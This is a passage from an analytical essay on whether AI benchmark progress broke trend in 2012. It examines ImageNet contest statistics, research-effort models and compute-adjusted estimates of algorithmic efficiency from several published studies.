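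A record is a maximum, and larger samples tend to have higher maxima. Let F(x) be the probability that a single submission scores x or less. The best of n independent submissions scores x or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = μ + σ·k(n)

where k(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

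| Number of submissions, n | k(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 14 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 120 | 2.57 |
| 480 | 3.02 |

Going from 30 to 120 equally good submissions raises the expected best result by 0.53 standard deviations, and going from 120 to 480 adds another 0.45. The ImageNet contest grew about fourfold, as in the first step. It received 29 entries across its three tasks in 2012 and, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 123 in 2014.

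The gain depends on how common exceptional scores are. If scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, going from 30 to 120 submissions would add about 1.4 standard deviations. The gain also depends on how similar the submissions are. If every pair of normally distributed scores has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would reduce a gain of half a standard deviation to a quarter.

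### Could extra entries have produced AlexNet's lead?

ImageNet's organisers published results for 16 entries in the 2012 classification task, two from AlexNet's team and 14 from five other teams. The other teams' error rates ranged from 26.2% to 41.0%, with a mean of 30.5% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. AlexNet's entry without extra data had an error rate of 16.4%, 9.8 points lower than the other teams' best entry.

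Luck with the test images was far too small to matter. Error rates were measured on 100,000 images, and the contest paper gives 99.9% intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. The runner-up's interval implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If entries differed only by noise of that size, four times as many entries would improve the expected best result by less than 0.1 points.

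The designs themselves varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. At that spread, going from 14 to 56 entries would lower the expected best error by about 3 points, less than a third of AlexNet's lead. Under the normal model, a field would need about 230 entries for its expected best to match AlexNet's error, or about 2,000 if the errors are first converted to log odds.

Even these numbers overstate the chance of a lucky draw. The same model predicts an error of about 21.9% for the best of the 14 other entries, but the actual figure was 26.2%. Eight of the 14, from three different teams, fell between 26.2% and 27.3%. Weaker entries, including two tuned on the 2010 data, make the standard deviation large without making a very good result any more likely.

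According to the team descriptions, all five teams built on Fisher vectors, which may explain why the leading entries were so close together. A Fisher vector is a long list of numbers that summarises how the small patches in an image differ from typical patches. The teams combined different colour and texture measurements and trained different classifiers, but further entries built on the same representation would probably have ended up near 26% as well.

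A separate analysis by ImageNet's organisers found that AlexNet also beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. It won by as much as 52 percentage points, on weasels, and lost by at most 6, on categories such as fountains and jigsaw puzzles.

This calculation undercounts attempts because teams try many versions privately and submit only a few. The file name of AlexNet's entry contains the numbers 131, 135, 137 and 145. If these are sequential training run numbers, the team had trained well over a hundred networks. Its result may therefore be the best of many attempts, but all at a kind of system that no other team entered.

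### Comparing contests with different numbers of teams

The contest had 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012, the year of AlexNet, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. More entrants therefore cannot explain the large improvement in the record between 2010 and 2012, but they could explain part of the later improvement.

A simple correction is to estimate what the winning error would have been if the same number of teams had entered every year. The last column below does this, without assuming a normal distribution, by averaging the winning error over every possible group of four teams from that year's classification task, using each team's best entry trained on contest data.

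| Year | Teams in classification | Winning error | Median error | Average winning error with four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 58.3% | 37.3% |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 33.5% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| 2013 | 18 | 11.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |

In the corrected series, the error falls by 11.5 points in 2011 and by about 6 points in each of the next two years, so the acceleration in 2012 disappears. But this result is misleading because the correction treats the departure of weak teams after 2010 as progress. Seven of the 11 teams in 2010 had errors above 50%, compared with one of the four in 2011. A count of entrants is useful only if they are of similar quality.

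The correction is more informative for 2013. If only six of that year's 18 teams had entered, as in 2012, the winning error would have been 13.0% on average instead of 11.7%. Extra entrants would account for about 1.3 points of the 4.7-point improvement. The remaining 3.4 points are still more than the 2.4-point gain between 2010 and 2011.

The median error is another check, because adding equally good teams does not systematically change it. It fell by more than 9 points in 2013, the year after AlexNet. Half of the 18 teams that year had a lower error than AlexNet's 16.4%, so the improvement did not depend on one exceptional entry. However, the median has the same problem with weak teams as the four-team correction, and its largest fall was in 2011.

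### Tuning on the test set

Repeated submissions can also raise a score without improving the system. A team that sees its test score after every change can keep the changes that happen to suit the test images. The reported record then overstates how well the system would do on new images.

The ImageNet organisers limited this by releasing the test images without their labels and scoring the submissions themselves. They published the 2010 labels after that year's contest but kept all later ones hidden. Between contests, researchers could submit their systems' results to an automatic server at most twice a week. The organisers reported no problems with abuse.

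The submission limit and the size of the test set give a rough idea of how much a team could gain just by submitting many systems and reporting the best. A team making two submissions a week for two years would submit 208 systems. At AlexNet's error rate, the standard error on 100,000 images is about 0.12 points. If the 208 systems were equally good and their test errors varied independently, the best would look about 0.3 points better than it was. Similar systems tend to fail on the same images, which would make the gain smaller. Deliberate tuning could make it larger, because a team can build each new version on the changes that seemed to work. The gain would have to be many times larger than 0.3 points to come close to the gains of 2012 to 2014.

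The risk is greater on smaller benchmarks. With 1,000 test images instead of 100,000, noise is ten times as large, and the same 208 submissions could produce a false gain of about 3 points. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of Kaggle contests in which several winners' gains were smaller than the evaluation noise. It also lists other ways to gain a small advantage, such as choosing favourable datasets or random seeds. A break test that pools many benchmarks should therefore give less weight to records with small test sets and many submissions.

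### Records in a growing field

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in sport. In 1975, Mark Yang modelled the records of a growing population, partly to explain why Olympic records fell so often. *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are* (Medford and Vaupel, 2019) sets out this model and applies it to people who lived to at least 110.

Suppose n₁ people compete in the first year, n₂ in the second, and so on, and all of them draw their results from the same distribution. Everyone who has competed so far is then equally likely to hold the record. The chance that someone sets a new record in year t is the share of all competitors so far who competed in that year:

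P(t) = n(t) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n(t))

With a constant population, this is 1/t, so records become rarer. If the population grows by a fraction θ every year, the chance settles at

P = θ / (1 + θ)

New records then keep arriving at a steady rate, even though average performance doesn't improve. Medford and Vaupel estimate that the number of people reaching 110 grew by 6.8% a year, which gives a 6.3% chance of a new lifespan record each year. Their model predicted about 8 records by 2014, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and 10 occurred.

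The same method applies to the ImageNet contest. If all 81 team entries from 2010 to 2014 had been equally good, the chance of a new record would have been 27% in 2011, 29% in 2012, 53% in 2013 and 44% in 2014. These events are independent under the model, so the chance of a record in all four years would have been about 2%. Growth in the number of teams is therefore a poor explanation for the unbroken run of records. The calculation probably overstates the chances for the last two years because it counts all teams, including some that entered only other tasks.

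How much a record improves is more informative than whether it improves. *Statistics of records* derives formulas for how much athletics records can be expected to improve when performance is constant, and finds true improvement in only 20–50% of the disciplines with world records.

In Yang's model, faster growth in the number of attempts can produce a slope change by itself. Suppose a field has already made 1,000 attempts, and all attempts are drawn from the same distribution. If the total then grows by 6.5% a year, the expected record rises by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next ten years. If the total grows by 40% a year, the expected record rises by about 0.9 standard deviations. A break test would correctly detect that the record had sped up, even though the average attempt had not improved.

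Improvements to an AI benchmark record usually get smaller as records accumulate. Erdil and Sevilla's *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) fits a model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks. In the model, the typical gain in log odds is proportional to the number of previous records raised to the power −0.57. The estimates imply a typical gain of 0.21 for the first improvement on a benchmark and 0.14 for the second. AlexNet was the second improvement in the ImageNet contest and gained 0.57 in log odds, about four times the typical amount. But gains vary widely, and the model implies that roughly 10% of second improvements would be at least that large. AlexNet's jump was less unusual among AI benchmarks in general than it was in the 2012 field.

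### Researchers as producers of ideas

Best-of-n calculations hold the quality of ideas fixed. Economists who study innovation instead assume that research improves quality and ask how much improvement a given amount of research buys. The relationship is called an idea production function. In its simplest form, used by Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*,

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

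Research productivity is defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the number of researchers doubles while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity halves. This is growth accounting applied to ideas instead of goods.

The best-known example in the study by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity is less than an eighteenth of what it was. Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in a range of industries, products and firms.

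Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to AI in a 2020 dissertation covering 93 machine learning benchmarks. Besiroglu measured research input by publications and found that research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year. Over ten years, a 4% annual fall leaves about two thirds of the original productivity, while a 26% annual fall leaves about 5%.

Progress can speed up even as research productivity falls. If the number of researchers grows by 30% a year and productivity falls by 10%, the growth rate still rises by 17% a year. Besiroglu's result therefore neither shows that the records slowed down nor rules out a break in 2012.

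On a benchmark, measured research productivity also depends on the scale used for error. If the same group of researchers halves a system's error every year, their productivity halves each year when measured in percentage points but stays constant on a logarithmic scale.

### Dividing by researchers and estimating their effect

Dividing a gain by the number of researchers does not estimate what the gain would have been with fewer of them. In the ImageNet contest, the gain in log odds per team was 0.03 in 2011, 0.10 in 2012, 0.02 in 2013 and 0.02 in 2014. It fell in 2013, the year after deep learning's first win, because four times as many teams entered and did not produce four times as much progress. The fall does not mean that research became several times less productive.

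A more general idea production function allows for this:

yearly gain = q·S^λ

Here S is the number of researchers, q is the quality of research opportunities and methods, and λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make about 1.4 times as much. Dividing progress by the number of researchers gives q only if λ is 1. Otherwise it gives q·S^(λ−1), which falls as researchers join the field if λ is below 1, even if q stays the same.

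The choice can determine whether a break remains. In the invented example above, the record improved by 0.15 log odds per year before 2012 and 0.45 per year afterwards. Suppose compute and data had no effect, but the number of researchers rose fourfold in 2012 and then stayed constant.

| Elasticity, λ | Predicted yearly gain after 2012 | Gain left for better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
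| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.79 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

An analyst who sets λ to 1 would conclude that methods became less productive after 2012, while one who sets it to 0.5 would find half of the acceleration still unexplained. As with the compute elasticity, we can't tell which value is right from the record alone, so λ has to be estimated by comparing fields, benchmarks or teams whose research effort grew at different rates.

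λ is probably below 1. Karl and colleagues argue that researchers often work on the same problem and reach similar conclusions. Their example is GoogLeNet and VGG, which came first and second in the 2014 ImageNet contest and were developed independently and in parallel. Researchers also rarely publish failed experiments, so others repeat them. But newcomers can also make existing researchers more productive, for instance by sharing code, which would push λ up.

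Duplication is only one explanation for falling research productivity. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the newer researchers may be working on other goals. *Against the burden of knowledge* makes this objection to Bloom and colleagues, comparing research spending to a car's fuel use and productivity growth to its acceleration. Knowing that the car is burning more fuel without accelerating faster is not enough to identify what is holding it back. In the formula above, an analyst who sees only the ratio cannot tell a fall in q from a value of λ below 1.

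A system's score depends directly on the compute used to train it, whereas researchers add to a stock of ideas that later systems can use. If researchers determine the yearly gain in the record, its level depends on all the research done so far. A break test that regresses the level of the record should therefore include accumulated research effort. Including only the current number of researchers would assume that their effect disappears when they leave.

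### What the available counts measure

The best-of-n correction and the idea production function need different counts. For the correction, the right starting point is the number of submissions to the particular benchmark. The production function would ideally use the number of full-time researchers working on the relevant problem, weighted by skill and counted before the results appeared, but analysts usually have to use a substitute.

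| Measure | Evidence on growth | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contest teams | 11 in 2010, 6 in 2012, 36 in 2014 | Ignores the size and quality of teams |
| Contest entries | 29 in 2012, 123 in 2014 | Counts variants of one system separately and misses private attempts |
| Papers | More than doubled from 2010 to 2021 on one count; doubled about every 23 months on another | Misses failed work and depends on which papers count as AI |
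| Authors | Average number per paper rose from 1983 to 2023 | Counts people again for each paper |
| Headcount | Depends on which jobs count as AI research | Ignores differences in skill, time and equipment |

Measured growth in research output depends heavily on which papers are counted, as the two counts cited by Karl and colleagues show. The broader count more than doubled in 11 years to almost 500,000 publications. The narrower one passed 4,000 papers a month in 2023 and was doubling about every 23 months, which would mean roughly fiftyfold growth if it continued for 11 years. In Yang's model, a doubling over 11 years gives a 6% yearly chance of a new record even if quality doesn't improve, while a doubling every 23 months gives 30%.

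Paper counts and author counts also grow at different rates. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find* uses publication data from Semantic Scholar to show that the average AI paper had more authors in 2023 than in 1983, with an even stronger increase among prominent preprints in roughly the last decade. If the number of papers doubles while the average team grows from two authors to four, the number of author credits quadruples. Counting papers would then understate the growth in research effort, but counting author credits could overstate it because a researcher who joins more projects spends less time on each.

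Headcount comes closest to the economic definition of labour, and Douglas and Verstyuk use it in their growth accounts for AI. But a national or field-wide headcount includes many people who never work on the benchmark. It may also miss engineers who make larger experiments possible.

These counts are weak evidence of how research effort changed around 2012. The count that more than doubled covers 2010 to 2021, and growth could have sped up or slowed within that period without affecting the average rate. The number of contest entrants clearly went from shrinking to growing rapidly, but the contest had started only two years earlier and was a small part of computer vision. A fair test would need the same measure, with the same definition of AI research, for at least several years before and after 2012. Without such data, an analyst should repeat the test with different measures and report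 whether the conclusion changes.

### Newcomers followed the result

The timing of the growth in teams suggests that deep learning attracted researchers as well as benefiting from their work. The 2013 contest had 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, after AlexNet's success in 2012. Many teams named Krizhevsky and colleagues' AlexNet paper as a reference for their methods.

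Benchmarking probably made this response faster. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace how the field came to rely on benchmarks from the late 1980s, after the US government pushed it towards measurable progress. They argue that clear scores helped AI absorb new talent quickly, because newcomers could see which approach was winning and show that they had improved on it. They also argue that deep learning then crowded out other lines of research. If so, submissions became more alike as the number of researchers grew, which reduces the benefit of having more submissions.

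Koch and Peterson attribute deep learning's rise more to large datasets and faster computers than to any major intellectual advance. Even on their account, the extra researchers came partly because deep learning had started to win. Subtracting all the progress they made would therefore remove some of deep learning's own effect. Adjusting for compute has the same problem. The 2012 jump is not affected, because the researchers drawn in by AlexNet arrived after it had won.

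## What do compute-adjusted studies that begin in 2012 show?

The best-known studies that adjust AI progress for compute use data that begin around 2012. Most find that better methods have since cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about two to four a year, so more compute cannot be the only reason the records kept improving. But the studies do not estimate how fast methods improved before deep learning, so they cannot be used on their own to test for a break in 2012.

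### Effective compute and effective data

The elasticity of 0.355 in the earlier examples comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of 124 ImageNet models. They took the models' results from published papers, using at most three models from each. They left out re-implementations of older models because the reported results were unreliable. They also left out models designed by automated search because these probably respond differently to compute.

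They treat a model's top-1 accuracy, P, as the product of two factors, one for compute and one for data:

P = s(C) × s(D)

Here s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It reverses the conversion to log odds. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = 0.889 + 0.159·(year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

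D = 1.783 + 0.019·(year − 2012) + 0.063·ln(images)

Compute and training images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The year terms represent better methods, so a newer model counts as if it had more compute or more data than it did.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, per natural-log unit | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| Year, in effective compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
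| Images, per natural-log unit | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |
| Year, in effective data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |

Predicted accuracy is the product of the two factors, so a shortage of data limits it. AlexNet has a compute factor of 0.709 and a data factor of 0.856, so its predicted accuracy is 60.7%, slightly below its actual accuracy of about 63%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.154 × 2.303 = 0.355 to C and raises the prediction to 66.5%. The log odds of the prediction rise by only 0.25, because the data factor has not changed. An analyst who subtracted the full 0.355 from a record set on AlexNet's training images would therefore overcorrect for the extra compute.

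The year coefficient in effective compute, 0.159, is the main residual in this study. One year of better methods is worth as much as 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03 natural-log units of compute, or about 2.8 times as much. The time for compute needs to halve is

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years

or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a slightly longer time because they averaged over resampled versions of their dataset. Their figure is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, which later authors round to nine months and 4 to 25. At the slow end, methods cut compute needs by a factor of 1.4 a year, and at the fast end by a factor of 10. The interval is wide partly because very different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well.

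The year coefficient in effective data is close to zero, and its interval includes zero. Better methods mainly helped researchers get more from their compute. There is no clear evidence that they also reduced the number of images a model needed.

### How much of the gain came from methods

In a model like this one, the value of extra compute depends on how good the methods already are, so there is no single correct way to divide a gain between compute and methods. Suppose a 2016 model has ten times AlexNet's compute and the same number of training images. The coefficients above predict an accuracy of 75.1%, 14.4 points higher than the prediction for AlexNet. If the extra compute is added first, it accounts for 5.8 of those points and better methods account for the other 8.6. If the better methods are added first, they account for 10.4 points and compute accounts for 4.0.

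Erdil and Besiroglu handle this with Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors can be changed. In the example, compute's share is the average of 5.8 and 4.0, which is 4.9 points or 34% of the gain, and methods account for the other 66%. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average over.

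They applied this to pairs of well-known models. The shares below are of gains in log odds, and the shares of gains in percentage points are similar. A dash means both models had the same amount of data.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 40% | 43% | 17% |
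| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 33% | 41% | 27% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 29% | 42% | 30% |

ResNet-50 belongs to the family of networks that won the ImageNet contest in 2015, and ResNeXt-101 is a slightly later design. BiT-L and ViT-e are later still, and their developers trained them on far more images. Averaging over the whole period, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to data.

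The first row is the most relevant to 2012, and it favours the view that deep learning was a break in method. But it measures progress between 2012 and 2015 only indirectly. The statistical model has one rate of improvement for all years, and most of the 124 AI models it was fitted to come from the later part of the period. The 65% therefore depends on applying a rate estimated mainly from later models to the first years of deep learning.

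In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the share for methods falls because later developers increased compute and data so much. The fall cannot be evidence that methods improved more slowly in later years, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant pace of improvement.

### Adding a time trend to compute

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used a simpler regression in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They gathered 1,058 papers from five areas of deep learning, and their main analysis relates the error of ImageNet models to the computation needed for a single pass through the network. The slope is −0.11 on logarithmic scales, so ten times as much computation goes with an error about 22% lower. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly 500 times as much.

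Computation alone explains 43% of the variance in ImageNet performance. Adding a time trend, as a rough measure of better algorithms, explains another 12% and doesn't weaken the estimated effect of computation. The trend implies that three years of better algorithms improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 11 months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months.

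The 43% and 12% are shares of the differences between models, not of progress over time, so they do not show that compute mattered more than three times as much as methods. Compute and time rose together, and because compute came first in the regression, the 43% includes all the variance that both could explain. The remaining 45% of the variance includes differences between good and bad designs of the same date, which a time trend cannot pick up.

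Thompson and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the time trend. They suggest that better algorithms may mostly reduce the computing power needed to reach existing levels of performance, and do less to raise the best performance. A record consists only of best performances, so it would show little of that kind of progress. They also suggest that finding better algorithms may itself take more computing power.

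They found that compute had very different effects on other benchmarks. For these they had to use a cruder measure of compute, hardware capacity multiplied by training time. A tenfold increase in this measure is associated with about 26% lower error in question answering and 15% lower error on ImageNet, but less than 5% lower error in object detection, machine translation and named-entity recognition. A break test that applied a single compute elasticity to all these benchmarks would adjust some records too much and others too little.

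Thompson and colleagues' ImageNet result is not independent of the nine-month estimate, because Erdil and Besiroglu extended the dataset that Thompson and colleagues had collected.

### The cost of matching AlexNet

Another approach is to retrain old and new models and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for 15 ImageNet models. Their target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which their own version of AlexNet reached after 90 passes through the training images. For each newer model, they counted the training operations needed to reach that target.

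By 2019, the most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so compute needs had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's Law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

The savings came from fewer passes through the data and fewer operations per pass. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, needed one-eleventh as many passes as AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 model, needed one twenty-second as many passes and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet's saving took about two years, which suggests that compute needs at first halved about once a year, faster than the later average, though this estimate rests on a single model.

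Unlike a regression, this kind of comparison doesn't require estimating an elasticity or separating compute from time, because accuracy is the same for every model and Hernandez and Brown could count the operations themselves. The result still depends on details of the training. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its original developers had stopped there, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) smoothly instead of in sudden steps often made newer models look two to four times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown think 44 is probably too low, because researchers had designed the newer models for high final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level with little compute.

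### Why the accuracy threshold matters

Erdil and Besiroglu object that a halving time measured this way depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. An old design can reach an easy target with moderate extra compute, so the new design saves little, but the old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes the saving look enormous too. They used their own model to calculate the halving time at several targets.

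| Target top-1 accuracy | Time for compute needs to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The sudden change at the bottom of the table comes from the data factor. In their model, a 2012 design trained on as many images as AlexNet cannot exceed 85.6% accuracy, however much compute it has. Near such a limit, a small improvement in method can replace a huge amount of compute.

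The accuracy threshold explains less of the disagreement between the two studies than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. They say that Hernandez and Brown got a slower rate partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold to reach. But at 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, their own model still gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder threshold, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found a tenfold reduction in the compute needed over four years, a halving time of 17 months, which is almost the same as for AlexNet.

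Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that re-implemented models benefit from modern software, which makes old designs look better. Faster software libraries are not a convincing reason, since both studies count operations and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. The simplest explanation may be statistical uncertainty, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

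### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They measured performance by the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Their main formula is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the effective number of adjustable weights, D is the effective amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Better methods increase effective N and D by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so savings in the two multiply.

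Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model on 231 systems evaluated on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The median across the versions is 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Many later authors instead quote the estimate from the March 2024 preprint, which is 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

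If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months, better methods reduced it about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in that period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of systems in their data shows a saving even half that large. Some methods also help more at larger scales, so yearly savings may not combine into one large saving on a small model.

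A Shapley value analysis attributes 60% to 95% of performance gains to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. The share for algorithms is 44% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 5% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 of 2019. As in the ImageNet study, the model uses a constant pace of algorithmic improvement, so the lower share reflects faster growth in inputs, not a slowdown in methods.

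Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also studied the effect of the transformer, a 2017 network design that became the basis of almost all leading language models. Accounting for size, data and date, they compared 103 transformers with 127 other systems, mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. They estimated that, at the scale of the largest recent models, an older design would need about 9.6 times as much compute to match a transformer (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). That is equal to nearly two years of average progress in algorithms.

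A similar comparison could show how much deep learning itself contributed, but it would need a large group of earlier systems with known inputs. Data are limited even within deep learning. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues excluded transformers, the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, so they could no longer tell whether methods had improved.

### Two regressions on the same data

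Ho, Denain and colleagues checked their main estimate, a sixfold yearly fall in compute needs, by regressing their combined capability scale on compute and release date:

capability = k·ln(compute) + b·(release date)

Here k is the effect of compute and b is the yearly gain from better methods. They found b to be 0.37 capability units a year, and the regression implies that compute needs fall 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. They warn that the correlation between compute and better algorithms affects this result too.

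Another of their checks, which estimated k from all models with known compute but left out the release date, shows how serious this problem is. Without dates, the regression attributed gains from better methods that arrived at the same time to compute, whose estimated effect rose to 0.22, compared with about 0.12 in the regression with dates. The implied yearly reduction in compute needs shrank to 3.5-fold, with an interval of 2.6 to 4.8.

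The two intervals do not overlap, although both regressions draw on the same collection of models. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within its own regression, and here the choice of regression affects the estimate more than that uncertainty does. Errors in the compute figures may also have inflated the higher estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Their estimates of the yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider this method unreliable because each comparison uses only about ten models.

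### Estimates from 2026

More recent work has not settled on a more precise figure. To model whether AI research could accelerate itself, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress, including the nine-month halving time for ImageNet and the 8.4 months for language models. He gave half the weight to a newer measure, the fall in the cost of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, this cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

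The fourth estimate is much lower, at a factor of about 2.6 in total between 2012 and 2023. It counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. The pooled result is a 2.5-fold fall a year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli notes that the available estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

| Study | Systems | Time for compute needs to halve | Yearly fall in compute needs |
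|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet models at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet models | 11 months | 2.2-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet models | 9 months | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 6 months | 3.9-fold (2.1 to 12) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression with dates | Language models on combined benchmarks | 3 months | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
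| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 9 months | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

Most of the estimates lie between 1.7-fold and 4-fold a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the studies share data, authors or methods, and the pooled estimate includes two of the others. Even so, they all point in the same direction, and a substantial residual remains in both image recognition and language modelling after adjustment for compute.

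None of these estimates adjusts for research effort, which also grew. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace of algorithmic progress.

### No earlier rate to compare

Methods can improve quickly without deep learning, so a large residual after 2012 is not by itself evidence of a break. Hernandez and Brown give the example of commercial programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which look for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, these programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. That is slightly faster than the 16-month doubling time for ImageNet, although the designer of the optimisation benchmark ran a company that sold such programs and had a reason to show large gains.

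A break test compares the residual after 2012 with the residual before it on the same benchmark. Suppose training compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before 2012 and by 0.6 afterwards, as in the invented example above. With Erdil and Besiroglu's coefficients, compute adds 0.07 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute in the first period and 0.21 in the second. Methods add 0.16 a year in the second period, but their contribution in the first period is unknown.

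| Yearly gain from methods before 2012 | Total yearly gain before | Total yearly gain after | Share of the speed-up due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 43% |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 53% |

Data that begin in 2012 fit all three rows equally well. A more precise estimate of the 0.16 would not help distinguish them.

Erdil and Besiroglu's data cannot show whether the pace changed after 2012 either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested for a change of pace, but the earliest date they tried was 2016, when deep learning was already well established.

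The studies also leave out the 2012 jump itself. Erdil and Besiroglu's model starts with AlexNet and absorbs its advantage over older systems into the constants 0.889 and 1.783. Hernandez and Brown define AlexNet's efficiency as 1. They point out that no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so the compute an older method would have needed to match it is unknown. They believe AlexNet was a significant advance in efficiency and that new capabilities of this kind might amount to an efficiency gain of 100 times or more, but they did not try to measure it.

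## Does a break remain in series that run across 2012?

Testing for a break in 2012 requires measures of performance and inputs from before and after that year. For AI as a whole, Douglas and Verstyuk's growth accounts, which cover about five decades, come closest to providing them. Douglas and Verstyuk did not test for a break, but in a rough check using their figures, compute growth sped up by about enough to explain the faster growth of benchmarks. For ImageNet, the training times of earlier systems allow a more direct check. The 2012 jump survives adjustment when compared with the 2010 winner, but may disappear when compared with a 2011 system.

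### How the model works

Douglas and Verstyuk use a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for combining capital and labour:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Here Y is the output of AI research, K is computing capital, L is the number of people and A is productivity. As in Solow's growth accounting, growth in A is what remains of growth in Y after subtracting 0.2 times growth in K and 0.8 times growth in L.

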